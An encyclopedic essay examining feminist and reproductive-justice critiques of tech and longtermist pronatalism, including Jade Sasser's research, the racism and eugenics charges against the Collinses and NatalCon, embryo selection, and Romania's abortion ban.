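# Feminist and reproductive-justice critiques of tech and longtermist pronatalism

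## Reproductive justice and Jade Sasser's research on population politics

Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children, or a policy meant to raise the number of births. Rulers have pursued such policies since ancient Rome, but the word now mostly refers to a movement that has formed around falling birth rates in the United States since about 2022. Elon Musk is its most famous advocate. People across party lines worry about birth rates, but pronatalism under that name is a right-wing cause, according to Hagen's (2025) *Who are pronatalists*, an NPR report on the movement and its NatalCon conference in Austin, Texas.

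The pronatalist movement has a tech wing, which favours reproductive technology, and a traditionalist wing, which favours religion, marriage and large families. The introduction to *Solving the birth rate crisis*, the Carolina Population Center's interview with a sociologist of fertility, similarly describes the movement's leaders as mostly white conservatives and tech elites. Some defenders also draw on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, because fewer births now could mean far fewer people later.

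Feminist writers argue that tech and longtermist pronatalism favours some people's children over others', threatens reproductive freedom, and treats childbearing as a means to a larger future. Many of their concepts come from older work, including reproductive justice, a framework that Black women in the United States created in 1994, and the research of Jade Sasser, a scholar of gender and population politics at the University of California, Riverside. Both originally responded to issues other than pronatalism, so some of their arguments may not apply to it.

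### What reproductive justice claims

Twelve Black women developed the reproductive justice framework in July 1994. One of them, the activist and academic Loretta Ross, told Saluk (2024), in *On Global Reproductive Justice*, that both sides of the abortion debate started too late, with the pregnancy. A woman without health care, money or physical safety may end a pregnancy she had planned, while a woman in better circumstances may keep one she had not planned. Ross concluded that understanding the decision requires looking at the woman's life around it.

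President Bill Clinton's plan to reform health care prompted the founders to act. Ross recalled in Mother Jones' *Reproductive Justice Was a Revolution. Here's Why It Matters in Trump 2.0* (2025) that they wanted only to answer the administration and Congress. Their open letter to Congress, published that August and signed by 836 Black women, demanded coverage of abortion regardless of ability to pay. It also demanded universal insurance, prenatal care, infertility treatment and care for people with HIV.

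Ross (2006), in *Understanding Reproductive Justice*, set out the rights in the form that most later writers use:

- the right to have a child;
- the right not to have a child;
- the right to parent the children one has, along with control over how one gives birth.

Ross added to these rights the "enabling conditions" that make them usable. SisterSong, a collective formed by sixteen organisations of women of color in 1997, later added bodily autonomy to the definition. Ross told Saluk that this addition goes back to the collective's Queer People of Color Caucus in 2004. SisterSong's definition, as quoted in Our Bodies Ourselves' *What Is Reproductive Justice?*, also calls for raising children in "safe and sustainable communities".

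Defending abortion covers only one item on that list. The right to have a child mattered to the women who wrote it down, because American doctors had sterilised Black, Latina and Indigenous women without real consent well into the 1970s. Before the 1980s, Ross writes, women of color who organised around reproductive health fought mainly against sterilisation abuse and teenage pregnancy. They also distrusted some of their pro-choice allies, who seemed to care more about limiting population than about women. Ross hoped American politics would come to divide between supporters of fertility control and supporters of reproductive justice, and she wanted her own side to include people who personally opposed abortion. Some critics took this as weaker support for abortion rights. Ross flatly denied it, and the framework includes the right to end a pregnancy.

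Reproductive justice also requires the state to do more than refrain from interfering. Ross compares this to air travel, where she says the government may not tell anyone where to fly but must make sure that planes are safe and that ordinary people can afford a ticket and get to the airport.

Critics of pronatalism can therefore use the framework to sort policies without objecting to births as such. Cheap childcare makes it easier to have and raise children, while a ban on contraception takes away the right not to have them. Ross applied the framework this way in the 2024 interview, where she attacked Musk and "techno-eugenicists" in passing and said that leaders who really wanted more children would pay for health care and childcare. The framework's weakness is its breadth. Ross holds that every economic activity is a reproductive-justice issue, which gives a government little help in choosing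 between, say, a housing subsidy and a maternity ward.

### *On Infertile Ground* and the campaign for fewer births

Sasser's first book, *On Infertile Ground* (2018), grew out of what she saw in Madagascar. As a Peace Corps health worker in a small town, she saw girls leave school to have babies and assumed that they lacked contraceptives. A few years later, working with a development organisation, she learned how agencies decided where to offer contraception. Madagascar is rich in rare species, and the services clustered around parks and protected areas. Sasser told the writer Meehan Crist on the London Review of Books podcast *Climate Politics and Procreation* that this pattern had nothing to do with what local people needed or wanted.

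Sasser did the research largely among Americans. *Climate change is worsening, but population control isn't the answer* (Eyrich, 2018) reports that Sasser spent nearly two years observing trainings and workshops on population advocacy, including those of a Sierra Club programme that has since closed. The programme, run by one of the largest environmental organisations in the United States, recruited mainly young American women. The *Review of On Infertile Ground* in Medical Anthropology Quarterly adds that Sasser interviewed students, corresponded with donors, went to conferences and watched advocates at work on Capitol Hill.

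Sasser found that population organisations had kept an old programme but described it in new language. From the 1950s to the 1980s, they spoke openly of population control and set targets for birth rates. A United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994 made such language unacceptable. Organisations began to speak of women's empowerment and of reproductive health and rights, but, as Sasser told Crist, they still assumed that an empowered woman would use contraception and have fewer children. Sasser calls the result populationism. Javiera Barandiaran, who reviewed the book for Society and Space, explains that populationists blame social and ecological problems on population numbers while upholding human rights and international development as the solution.

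Sasser calls the central figure of populationism the sexual steward, a woman in the Global South who manages "her fertility and the environment responsibly for the greater good". Nobody forces her choice, but everyone around her has already decided which choice is right.

The book describes how the network keeps promoting this figure. Donors look for sympathetic scientists and fund research that links population to climate. Organisations then train students to present the findings to legislators. Most of the students were born in the 1980s and 1990s and knew little about the history of forced sterilisation, so the work looked to them like a straightforward feminist cause. At one youth reception, Sasser saw photographs of pregnant, dark-skinned women, displayed to "get people in the door". At another meeting, a white woman in her fifties walked out, saying she had heard all this in the seventies.

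The organisations also borrowed the phrase "reproductive justice". Sierra Club trainers used it to signal progressive values and to distance themselves from the history of population control, and Sasser argues that they watered it down. Ross had warned in 2006 that mainstream groups might replace "pro-choice" with the new phrase and change nothing else. The Medical Anthropology Quarterly review fairly criticises the book for paying more attention to how the term was used than to the reproductive-justice movement, which had its own record of environmental campaigning and its own critique of population control.

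Sasser's evidence is strongest on how advocates think and talk. Apart from the episode in Madagascar, she offers less evidence of what happened to women in the countries the advocates had in mind. Her factual case against the campaigns is that companies, governments and militaries drive climate change by burning fossil fuels and clearing forests, and that the largest emitters have lower birth rates than the countries the campaigns target. She goes too far when she tells Crist that population growth does not cause these emissions. A country's emissions equal its population multiplied by emissions per person, so population has some effect, though only a small one in the poorest countries. Barandiaran's version, that population growth is neither the only nor the main cause of environmental decline, is easier to defend. Sasser told Eyrich that she strongly supports access to contraception as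 part of broader health services.

In *A Feminist Exploration of 'Populationism'*, Bhatia, Sasser and colleagues (2020) argue that experts since Cairo have treated population control as history, leaving feminist critics without a word for its present forms. They distinguish three strategies: demopopulationism, which tries to optimise numbers of people; geopopulationism, which tries to optimise spaces; and biopopulationism, which tries to optimise life itself. Optimising numbers can mean increasing them, so demopopulationism also covers a government that wants more births. Biopopulationism could plausibly cover a company that ranks embryos by their genes. Both applications extend the original paper, which Bhatia and colleagues developed from a May 2016 workshop on population and climate change, years before the new pronatalism had much of a public profile.

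### How much of the argument applies to campaigns for more births

*On Infertile Ground* criticizes campaigns to reduce births in the Global South, not pronatalism, so anyone who cites it against Musk has to explain how its argument applies to him.

Sasser objects to treating women's fertility as a tool for a collective goal, whether the goal is fewer births or more. In a pronatalist version of her argument, the sexual steward would have a third child out of duty to the pension system or civilisation instead of the planet. The observation about soft pressure also applies, because an organisation can speak sincerely of choice and still prefer one answer, so that a woman who gives the other seems to have let everyone down.

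Still, a collective motive is not enough to condemn a policy. Ross told Saluk that the American government paid for free childcare during the Second World War because it needed women in the workforce, and she cites this as proof of what a government can do when it has the will. The motive was instrumental, but mothers were better off. The problem in Madagascar was that clinics were placed to help protect forests, so women far from a park got less care. This suggests asking whether a pronatalist programme's birth target changes what people are offered, and who goes without.

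Other parts of Sasser's argument do not apply to pronatalism at all. Her argument about emissions implies that cutting births in Nigeria is a poor way to fight climate change, but it has no bearing on whether an ageing population harms South Korea or Italy, which needs its own evidence. The power relations also differ. Sasser studied donors and volunteers in a rich country who made plans for poor women abroad, while the new American pronatalists mostly address women in their own society, who can vote against them. Populationism, as she defines it, uses the language of rights and development, whereas much of the traditionalist wing of pronatalism openly appeals to duty and faith, so critics have fewer hidden motives to expose.

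### *Climate Anxiety and the Kid Question*

Sasser's second book, *Climate Anxiety and the Kid Question* (2024), turns from policy abroad to private decisions at home, asking how climate change affects young Americans' feelings about having children. She had expected to hear earlier environmentalists' worry that overpopulation would harm the planet. In an August 2025 radio interview, *Climate Anxiety and the Kid Question, with Jade Sasser*, she told Sarah Ray that many of the people she listened to worried instead about what environmental conditions would do to their children.

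The book is based on a national survey and dozens of interviews, which Sasser conducted in 2021 and 2022, mostly with people of color. She told Crist that she added some white interviewees for comparison. In an extract from the book, Sasser describes interviewees who all had college degrees. Most had lived in Southern California, and most had taken classes in environmental studies. Climate was often one worry among several. Rosalind, a 38-year-old Black scientific researcher, named racism as her main reason for not having children and spoke of friends who fear what the police might do to their teenage sons. Elena, 22, is certain that she wants no children and tells men so on the first date. Juliana, 23, plans to have a child even though some of her friends disapprove of having children.

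The survey dates from September 2021 and covers people aged 22 to 35. A national survey organisation distributed it, according to the news site The 19th. The 19th and *Climate Anxiety and the Kid Question* (Baltazar Martinez, 2024), an article from Sasser's university, both report 2,521 respondents, while the journal article on the survey, *Climate emotions, parenting plans, and racial difference in the United States* (Sasser and Merchant, 2024), reports 2,489. Respondents needed at least a high-school education and had to believe that climate change is real. Sasser capped the number of white respondents so that half the participants were people of color, split roughly evenly between Black and Latino participants.

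Women of color were the most likely to plan to have at least one child fewer than they wanted because of their feelings about climate change. Sasser told Crist that race mattered more to this answer than any other variable, regardless of the respondent's income, education, religion or region. People of color also reported more trauma and fear. Yet Sasser told Inside Climate News in *Should We Be Having Babies In a Warming World?* that they were the most likely to report positive or action-oriented feelings about parenting, such as motivation, determination and optimism. White women were the least likely to report anything positive about parenting during climate change, and white men most often said they felt numb or checked out. The most joyful answers came from Black women who practised Christianity. Sasser, who is Black herself, connects their answers to the Black church's long role as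 a refuge. This is her interpretation, since the survey did not ask people why they felt as they did.

The abstract of Sasser and Merchant's article identifies race as a statistically significant factor but includes no percentages, and neither do Sasser's interviews, so they don't show how large the differences are. In a sample of about 2,500, a fairly modest gap can be statistically significant, so "most likely to" should not be taken to mean that most women of color plan smaller families because of the climate. The survey also left out people who doubt climate change, so it cannot show how common this worry is among young Americans in general.

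Other research supports some of Sasser's findings. Yopo Díaz, Gómez Aguirre and Watkins (2025) reviewed 59 empirical studies in *From conception to care* and found, mainly in European data, that people who worry more about climate change intend to have fewer children. A Canadian study, *The role of climate change anxiety in shaping childrearing intentions*, found the same link in British Columbia, independent of respondents' social background. The evidence on race is more mixed. Inside Climate News cites a Yale study in which Hispanic Americans were five times as likely as white Americans to feel climate anxiety, and Black Americans twice as likely. But in *Hope and Fear*, a survey of older adolescents in Northern California, minority students reported fewer negative emotions about climate change than their peers. Those respondents were younger than Sasser's and came from one region, which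 may explain the contrast. Other researchers need to replicate her finding about race and family size before it can be treated as strong evidence.

This evidence also concerns people's plans, and Sasser told Inside Climate News that planning and behaviour are different and that the book is "not predictive". She told Ray that Americans have their first child at about 27 on average, so it will take around ten years to learn what Generation Z does. She also does not present climate as the main reason for low birth rates. She told Ray that economic worries always come first in such surveys, and in an earlier interview with MacArthur, *How climate anxiety is shaping people's decisions to have kids*, she said that most young people's decisions about children are not specifically about climate change.

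These women expect to have fewer children than they want, which matters to the dispute over pronatalism. In reproductive-justice terms, that gap is a loss of the right to have a child, and it comes from doubt about whether one could raise the child safely. A pronatalist could readily cite the same figure. Sasser insists that she does not advocate against having children, and she and a moderate pronatalist would agree that something is stopping people from having the families they want. They would disagree about the remedy. Sasser wants action on climate change, mental-health care and stronger support networks for parents, whether or not these changed the birth rate.

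### What Sasser has said about the new pronatalism

Neither book is about the new pronatalism. The first came out in 2018, before the movement took its present form, and neither pronatalism nor Musk appears in the second book's chapter titles. Sasser's direct comments on the movement come from interviews.

Sasser's fullest comments are in her conversation with Ray. Ray brought up Musk and his many children, along with Vice President JD Vance's remark about "childless cat ladies". Sasser did not mention Musk in her answer, but said that Vance wanted to strip childless women of political influence, and that politicians who talk this way perform a concern for families that she does not believe they feel. She also recalled that a politician with pronatalist views had attacked published extracts from her book, claiming that the research itself would discourage young people from having children.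 She then said that "efforts to make populations grow are also a component of population control", a claim that ties her earlier work to the present. Her example was *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion and left the matter to the states.

She made this remark in a radio interview, without basing it on a study of pronatalists, and it fits poorly with what she had told Crist some years earlier. She told Crist that population control removes people's "agency and autonomy" over their own bodies, and she classed forced birth with forced sterilisation. By that definition, an abortion ban counts as population control, but a cash payment to new parents does not, since they can refuse it. By the wording she used with Ray, the payment might count too, because it was designed to raise the birth rate. Critics who call pronatalism a form of population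 control need to decide which definition they mean. Under the narrower one, they have to show coercion. The broader one is easier to meet, but it would also cover generous parental leave in any country whose government hoped for more babies.

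## The charge of racism and eugenics against Musk, the Collinses and NatalCon

Sasser studied people who wanted fewer births. Journalists and campaign groups have done most of the scrutiny of people who now want more, and often accuse them of wanting only babies of a certain kind. In September 2026 the reproductive-rights group Reproaction introduced a blog post, *Have More Babies than You Can Afford*, with the line that pronatalists "just want more white, Christian babies". The National Women's Law Center has called the movement eugenicist and misogynist, according to Common Dreams. NPR's *They say they want Americans to have more babies* (2025) describes students outside the 2025 NatalCon chanting "racists" and "neo-Nazis" at arriving guests.

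Such slogans combine three accusations: that the movement worries mainly about white or Western births, that it gives a platform to race science (the claim that races differ by nature in intelligence or character), and that it practises eugenics when it selects embryos. Each needs its own evidence, because one can be true of a person when the others are not. For example, a couple who screen their embryos for cancer risk may have no interest in race.

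### Whose births the movement worries about

Malcolm and Simone Collins, a Pennsylvania couple who worked in venture capital, founded the advocacy group Pronatalist.org in 2021. A Business Insider reporter visited their farmhouse for a November 2022 feature and also spoke to people who knew Musk, some of them anonymously. The Collinses told the reporter that if each of their descendants had at least eight children for 11 generations, the family would outnumber today's world population. Eight to the 11th power is about 8.6 billion, so the arithmetic works if no two descendants have children together. Simone hoped that the successors of their small circle would "become the new dominant leading classes in the world". A former close colleague of Musk's said that Musk thought wealth was directly linked to IQ and urged the rich men he knew to have as many children as possible. These remarks are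 snobbish, but they are about class, ability and family line, and none of them mentions race.

An undercover reporter for HOPE not hate, a British group that investigates the far right, spoke to the Collinses by video in September 2023 and met them twice in London that autumn. HOPE not hate's *Breed or Die* quotes Malcolm Collins as saying that they tell journalists the campaign isn't just for elites, but "in truth, we do target the elites unfortunately". He adds that they spread their ideas within a narrow, influential network because "they are also the people we want having kids". Malcolm later replied that he had been describing a marketing strategy, in which ideas reach the rest of society through elites. That explains the first remark, but the second is about who should have children.

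The undercover recordings are better evidence than most of what the Collinses tell the press, because the couple seek controversy. Simone told NPR as much, and The Week's *Pronatalists stir controversy in era of falling birth rates* quotes Malcolm as saying that being "human clickbait" is "kind of our job". The Guardian's 2024 profile of them, as Luke Munn relays it in The Conversation, dwelt on their home life, including an unheated house and a slap Malcolm gave his two-year-old in front of the reporter, but these details don't show whose births the couple care about.

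Malcolm's view of who should have children comes from a belief in "dysgenics", the idea that a population's genes get worse because less intelligent people have more children. As evidence, he cited a study in which the average IQ of American university students fell by 0.2 points a year. HOPE not hate found that the study attributes the fall to the growth of higher education. About 10 percent of young Americans went to university in 1940, compared with 60 percent now, so the average student would score lower even if nobody's intelligence had changed. The geneticist Adam Rutherford told the group that he had seen no meaningful data showing that dysgenics is occurring.

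Musk has voiced a similar worry, writing that it would probably be bad if smart people had fewer children in each generation, and that richer people have fewer children. The sociologist Karen Guzzo told NPR that the second claim is out of date. College-educated American women were less likely than others to have children in the 1980s and 1990s, but now they mostly have them later. Musk usually discusses birth rates in terms of humanity as a whole, and he told Fox News in March 2025 that the rate was very low "in almost every country". He has also promoted a speech by a Dutch activist, adding that low birth rates in Europe could lead to "dead civilizations". The New Republic's *Elon Musk's Weird Obsession With "Low Birth Rates" Takes an Ugly Turn* describes the speech as white nationalist. But in 2021 Musk gave $10 million to a population research group at the University of Texas whose head,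 Dean Spears, works on global health. Spears told Kiera Butler, for her 2025 investigation in Mother Jones, that the gift had not influenced the group's work.

The Collinses reply that they want variety. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Simone said they did not need the world's population to keep growing and worried instead about particular groups disappearing. Malcolm became interested in pronatalism while working in South Korea, where the fertility rate was about 0.8 children per woman when Business Insider wrote about the couple. That origin is hard to reconcile with a concern for white births alone. But Malcolm has also appealed to racial fear. He told an Australian outlet in 2024 that daily reminders that people like you might be "replaced" give a strong motive to have children. The word refers to the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory in which elites deliberately replace white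 populations with immigrants.

At NatalCon, the concern with Western births is much more open. Jack Posobiec, a far-right activist who gave the keynote at the 2025 opening dinner, called for a war for Western civilisation in which "natalism is our sword and shield". Butler writes that many pronatalists also reject immigration as an answer to ageing and say that immigrants impose their own cultures. Rejecting immigration as an answer isn't proof of racism. Migration doesn't add to the world's population, so it can't help someone who fears that humanity is shrinking. But a pronatalist who worries about American pensions or labour shortages needs a reason to prefer an American baby over an immigrant nurse who can start work at once. Some prefer the baby for cultural reasons, while believers in the Great Replacement do so for racial ones.

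Theodore Roosevelt popularised an older version of this fear in the early 1900s under the name "race suicide". The historian Alexandra Stern told NPR that people who used the phrase feared white, middle-class women were going to college instead of having babies, while poor people and Italian, Polish and Jewish immigrants were having too many. Those fears led to programmes that sterilised people officials judged unfit. Stern says today's pronatalists mostly know this history and try to distance themselves from it, though she thinks a belief in genetic hierarchy often underlies their views.

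Kimberly Mutcherson, a law professor at Rutgers who works on reproductive justice, told Prospect that, as a Black queer woman, she had noticed that the people alarmed about American births are "not concerned that I am not having enough babies". Her criticism is about whose births people campaign for, so it doesn't depend on anyone's hidden beliefs. A movement that simply wanted more births would have good reason to ask the women of color in Sasser's survey what kept them from having the families they wanted. But this is a personal observation, and nobody seems to have studied systematically whose families pronatalist groups try to help.

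On this evidence, the claim about white births holds for some of NatalCon's prominent speakers. It is weaker against the Collinses, who say they prefer clever and successful people. That is a different preference, though it also deserves criticism and could easily favour white families in a country where wealth and schooling are so unequal by race. "Christian" also fits the Collinses badly, since they practise a religion they invented.

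### Race science and the speakers at NatalCon

NatalCon's organiser is Kevin Dolan, a former data scientist. Butler reports that an antifascist group identified him in 2021 as the author of anonymous racist, antisemitic and homophobic posts, and that he lost his job. He has since argued for "selective breeding" on his Substack. Some coverage, including The Austin Chronicle's *Eugenics Controversy Looms Over Natal Conference at UT's AT&T Center* (2025), names the Collinses as organisers, but Butler, who met them in Austin, says they were not.

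Before the first conference, in late 2023, the same newspaper examined the published line-up in *The Eugenic Circus Comes to Town* (2023) and reported that one speaker, the blogger Razib Khan, had spent a decade arguing that race is a biological truth. The sociologist Aaron Panofsky and his colleagues had already named Khan as a face of an online movement that tries to distort genetics to support racial hierarchy. Gaby Del Valle then reported on the conference for Politico. An extract of her report, *The Far Right's Campaign to Explode the Population*, quotes Dolan telling the audience that he is not "trying to have grandkids so they can fund Medicare". In Del Valle's account, the speakers cared less about the economic case for more births than about their cultural aims.

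At the 2023 conference, Charles Haywood, a businessman who later sponsored the 2025 conference, told the audience that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the laws that followed it were probably the most destructive in American history. NPR reports that the crowd applauded. Jared Taylor, a prominent white nationalist, attended as a guest, according to HOPE not hate. Malcolm Collins, who spoke there, said he hadn't known Taylor was coming.

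About 200 people attended the second NatalCon, in Austin in March 2025, twice as many as the first. The Barbed Wire's *Gross. Natalist Conference Is Returning to Austin with Race Science, Eugenics* relays the Guardian's report, published before the conference, that the speakers included race-science influencers and the founder of a company that screens IVF embryos for IQ. NPR's reporter attended and found that several speakers had published with Passage Press, which sells books claiming that Black people are by nature more criminal and less intelligent than white people. Its founder, Jonathan Keeperman, spoke at the conference and sponsored it.

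Dolan refused Butler a press pass, and later apologised after security guards escorted her out of the opening dinner. She obtained recordings of the speeches, which were bland apart from Posobiec's. Keeperman complained that parents drive their children to too many activities, and the pseudonymous author Peachy Keenan spoke about maternal love. The speakers were much harsher online. Keeperman used slurs and mocked the idea of welcoming immigrants, while a British speaker who calls himself Raw Egg Nationalist had posted a meme that ranked people by eye colour, with the blue-eyed as kings and some of the brown-eyed as untouchables.

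Dolan does not deny inviting such people. He told NPR that excluding everyone others have labelled racist would mean losing many thoughtful people with something new to say, and that progressives frightened by dangerous ideas "just may not be a fit". He also said he wanted a solution that worked for everyone and called it a tragedy that liberals were not raising children. Keenan, however, had told the 2023 conference that pronatalists did not really want to market their cause to progressive feminists.

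Other participants disliked the label. The economist Bryan Caplan, who spoke in 2025, told NPR that calling a whole crowd Nazis was odd. In his blog post *Reflections on Natal-Con*, he says journalists asked whether it bothered him to appear with "a few possibly deeply evil speakers", and he answered "only slightly", since he is grateful for any audience. Another attendee, writing in From the New World's *The Natalism Conference*, reported meeting only "normal, agreeable social conservatives". Butler's conversations partly support this. She met a single man caring for two parents with dementia, and a woman who had been through many rounds of IVF and wanted to know whether anyone was improving it.

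Dolan chose his speakers, some of them twice, and took money from two men with openly extreme views, so NatalCon does give race science a platform. The speaker list is good evidence about the organisers, but much weaker evidence about the audience and weaker still about pronatalists who did not attend. Jacobin's *"NatalCon" and the Contradictions of the Pronatalist Right* (2025) describes a coalition with little in common beyond a wish for more babies, and the programme also had Catholic speakers such as Terry Schilling, who told Catholic News Agency that he would talk about involved fathers. Sharing a stage with Keeperman doesn't make Schilling a believer in racial hierarchy, though it does lend the event some of his respectability. The political theorist Michael Feola told NPR that the movement now puts forward more presentable arguments and speakers, which is what Butler heard on the recordings.

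The Collinses have given race science a platform on their podcast. Edward Dutton, a writer who argues that Black people are less intelligent than white people for genetic reasons, has appeared on it, and both of them have appeared on his. Malcolm urged listeners to buy Dutton's book on schools. After HOPE not hate showed him a passage from it about Black children, he said they regretted the recommendation and would not have made it had they known. NPR found the episodes still online in 2025. The couple call white nationalism evil and have devoted an episode to mocking scientific racism. Malcolm says offering a "non-racist avenue" for talking about fertility and genetics draws people away from racist movements, but he declined to name anyone he had won over. In her NPR interview, Simone condemned white nationalists and then said they were only pointing out that "different genetic groups have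 different general traits", which sounds more like a concession than a rebuttal.

### Embryo selection and the word "eugenics"

In polygenic embryo screening, the technology behind the third accusation, a clinic creates several embryos by IVF and a laboratory reads the DNA of each one. The laboratory adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a score for a trait such as heart disease risk, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. The scores give risk relative to other people, so a large percentage difference can mean a tiny difference in the chance of getting a rare disease. The parents also choose among only a few sibling embryos, which limits how much their choice can change the outcome.

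The Collinses have used such scores both to avoid disease and to pursue intelligence. In September 2026 Simone told the journalist Holly Baxter about choosing between two embryos for what would be her sixth child. One had a genetic risk marker for Alzheimer's and the other had one for cancer. In Baxter's *Pronatalism is Desperate to Recruit Women Into its Bizarre Reality* (2026), Simone says she chose the embryo with the cancer marker because Alzheimer's research had recently suffered a setback. Many parents who would never attend a NatalCon might make the same choice.

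Intelligence mattered more in an earlier round of embryo selection. The testing company, Genomic Prediction, officially scored embryos for only 11 disorders, but it gave the couple the raw data, and they had another firm analyse it for what they called "the fun stuff". They ranked the embryos in a spreadsheet, giving most weight to traits related to mental performance, including brain fog and ADHD, and the top-ranked embryo became their third child. Malcolm later told HOPE not hate's undercover reporter that they would "never choose a child that is less privileged in IQ" than either parent. It is doubtful that they got what they wanted, because, as Stanford law professor Hank Greely told Business Insider, it isn't clear how much genes contribute to many of the traits they were looking for.

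Daphne Martschenko and Julia Brown, who study the ethics of genetics and reproduction, call this "free market eugenics" in The Hastings Center's *More and "Better" Babies*. They mean eugenics driven by customer demand, without state force. They compare it to the Better Babies contests at American state fairs, where doctors measured young children and gave prizes to those closest to an ideal. Mary DeGarmo, a former schoolteacher, started the first contest in Louisiana in 1908 because infant deaths alarmed her. Only white children could enter, and eugenicists soon used the contests to encourage the winners' parents to have more children. Martschenko and Brown set an advertisement for the contests beside one from the testing company Nucleus Genomics, which tells customers to "have your best baby".

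Similar slogans don't prove similar harm. Martschenko and Brown's better argument is that an expensive test is combined with a belief that its buyers should have more children than other people. The price alone would be a reason to subsidise the test, as governments do with other medical care, but the belief would remain even if the test were free.

Malcolm rejects the label because he defines eugenics as a state or social group "attempting to force genetic choices on an entire population". Force does matter, since the women whom American doctors sterilised lost the ability to have children, whereas Simone lost nothing she wanted to keep. But his definition is too narrow, because historians count the Better Babies contests as part of the eugenics movement even though nobody forced parents to enter them. A broader definition, under which eugenics is any attempt to improve a population's inherited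 traits by influencing who reproduces or which embryos are born, covers both the contests and Malcolm's wish for more children among the elite. It may not cover a couple who only want to spare their own child a disease, since they may not be thinking about the population. Calling a choice eugenics therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

Some critics on the right also object. The anti-abortion group Students for Life (2023) regards embryos as persons, so it thinks the Collinses let some people live and reject others for their genes. Simone's defence is that she is not eliminating people, only selecting within her own genetic pool. Whether this works depends on whether embryos are people. Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has criticised "selective pronatalism".

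The moral philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell offers the most direct defence of genetic selection. Under his parity principle, a trait worth promoting by environmental means is also worth promoting by genetic ones. Most people approve of removing lead from pipes to protect children's brains, and of paying for good schools. If intelligence is worth promoting in these ways, the principle implies that there is nothing suspect about selecting embryos for it, as long as the method is safe and works.

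The principle is a good answer to people who find genetic methods disturbing just because they are genetic. But clean water helps a child who already exists, while embryo selection brings one possible child into the world instead of another, so it makes nobody cleverer. Chappell can reply that a world with healthier or more capable people is better even if no particular person has gained, though a critic who thinks morality is about what we owe to actual people will not accept this. Methods also differ in their side effects. Cleaning a city's water helps every child who drinks it, whereas costly screening helps a few families and may suggest that people with the unwanted trait should not have been born.

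Chappell's parity principle concerns how parents may promote a trait, and it does not imply that clever parents should have more children than others. Someone could accept the principle, choose an embryo with a low risk of schizophrenia, and still find Malcolm Collins's remarks about "the dumb ones" contemptible.

### Did Simone Collins write an executive order?

Martschenko and Brown also state that Simone wrote a recent Trump executive order on medals for mothers, which would mean that the government had adopted part of the Collinses' programme. In April 2025, the New York Times reported only that the couple had sent the White House several draft orders, including one for a "National Medal of Motherhood" for women with six or more children. WLS-AM (2025), a Chicago radio station that summarised the report, adds that officials had made no decisions. Butler likewise describes the medal as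 one of the couple's suggestions. Simone helped to draft a proposal, but none of these accounts describes an order that Trump signed.

The Collinses' proposed medal for mothers of six or more children has an ugly precedent in Nazi Germany, which introduced a cross for mothers of large families in 1938 and gave none to Jews. No account of the Collinses' draft mentions a racial condition, and the medal would not force anyone to have more children. Another proposal before the White House would pay every American mother $5,000 after delivery, whatever her race.

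## Whether pronatalism threatens reproductive freedom

A woman can turn down a medal or $5,000, so neither takes away her control over whether to have children. Many feminist critics expect worse to follow. Their argument has four steps:

1. A government or movement decides that women are having too few children and sets out to raise the birth rate.
2. It tries money, services and praise, and the birth rate barely moves.
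3. It turns to pressure, or restricts abortion and contraception.
4. Women with the least money and power pay most of the price, since richer women can travel or buy their way around a restriction.

The demographer Leslie Root makes most of this argument explicitly in Spectre's *Non-natalism* (2026). There is fairly strong historical evidence that incentives raise births less than hoped. Root cites research from several countries in which tax credits, paid leave and universal preschool raised births only slightly. In *Elon Musk and others urging people to have more kids*, Ma (2024) reports an Italian example from the researchers Emily Klancher Merchant and Win Brown. Italy's Family Act of 2020 subsidised childcare and lengthened paternity leave, yet the birth rate kept falling. The act didn't reverse the trend, though the rate might have fallen faster without it.

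The total fertility rate, the usual measure of fertility, can also make a policy look worse than it is. It adds up the birth rates of women of every age in a single year, and in the United States it was 1.6 children per woman in 2024. When women postpone having children, the rate drops even if they later have as many as their mothers did. Root points out that American women reaching the end of their childbearing years have averaged 1.9 to 2 children for three decades. She concedes that this figure may fall too.

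Root predicts that small social programmes will inevitably fail to raise births, and that their failure will be used to justify limits on abortion and contraception, or even efforts to steer women out of higher education. She draws on the sociologist Philip Cohen, who borrowed a theory called "pyrrhic defeat" from criminology. In the original theory, heavy policing fails to reduce crime, and officials then use the remaining crime to justify more policing. People who want women back at home could use low birth rates in the same way. But a government whose baby bonus failed could also spend more, admit more immigrants or give up. The Scandinavian countries have supported parents for decades without banning abortion.

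Michelle Oberman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks restrictions on reproductive freedom have already begun. The abstract of her article *The Pronatalist Problem*, given in Legal Theory Blog's *Oberman on the Pronatalist Problem* (2026), describes an "alliance of convenience" between tech figures who want higher fertility and religious conservatives who want more marriages and larger families. In her account, the alliance uses tech platforms to glorify traditional families and weaken trust in hormonal contraception, and it uses its influence on the Trump administration to dismantle access to contraception. The American pronatalists she describes have made little use of incentives. Her version is easier to check because it concerns what the government is doing now.

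Oberman opposes some attempts to influence birth rates but supports what she calls "positive pronatalist" policies, citing examples from Scandinavia and elsewhere in Europe, and says they stabilise declining fertility. Root reads the evidence less optimistically, and fertility in the Nordic countries has fallen considerably since about 2010. The policies may still be worth having for other reasons.

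### Romania's abortion ban

Oberman draws historical parallels with Nazi Germany and Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu. Romania is the better test of the argument because its government banned abortion suddenly and a later government lifted the ban just as suddenly.

In October 1966 Ceaușescu's government banned abortion, then Romania's main method of birth control, for most women under 45 who had fewer than four children. Modern contraceptives were hard to get. Births nearly doubled, from about 274,000 in 1966 to about 528,000 in 1967. Then women found illegal ways to end pregnancies, and by 1983 the fertility rate was back to about two children per woman. The government responded by tightening the rules and sending doctors into workplaces to examine women for pregnancy.

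*Reproductive Health in Romania* (Hord, David and colleagues, 1991) put the country's maternal mortality in 1989 at 159 deaths per 100,000 live births, the highest recorded in Europe. It attributed an estimated 87 percent of these deaths to illegal and unsafe abortions. The new government legalised abortion within days of Ceaușescu's fall that December, and maternal mortality roughly halved the following year.

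Oberman's conclusion from such cases, that coercion consistently fails to produce a lasting rise in births, is too simple for Romania. In *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education, and Fertility* (2010), the economist Cristian Pop-Eleches estimated that women who spent most of their fertile years under the ban had about half a child more than they otherwise would have. The increase was larger among less-educated women, which fits the critics' claim about who is harmed most. Critics of coercion should therefore be careful about resting their case on its failure, and a ban that permanently raised births would still force women through pregnancies they didn't want.

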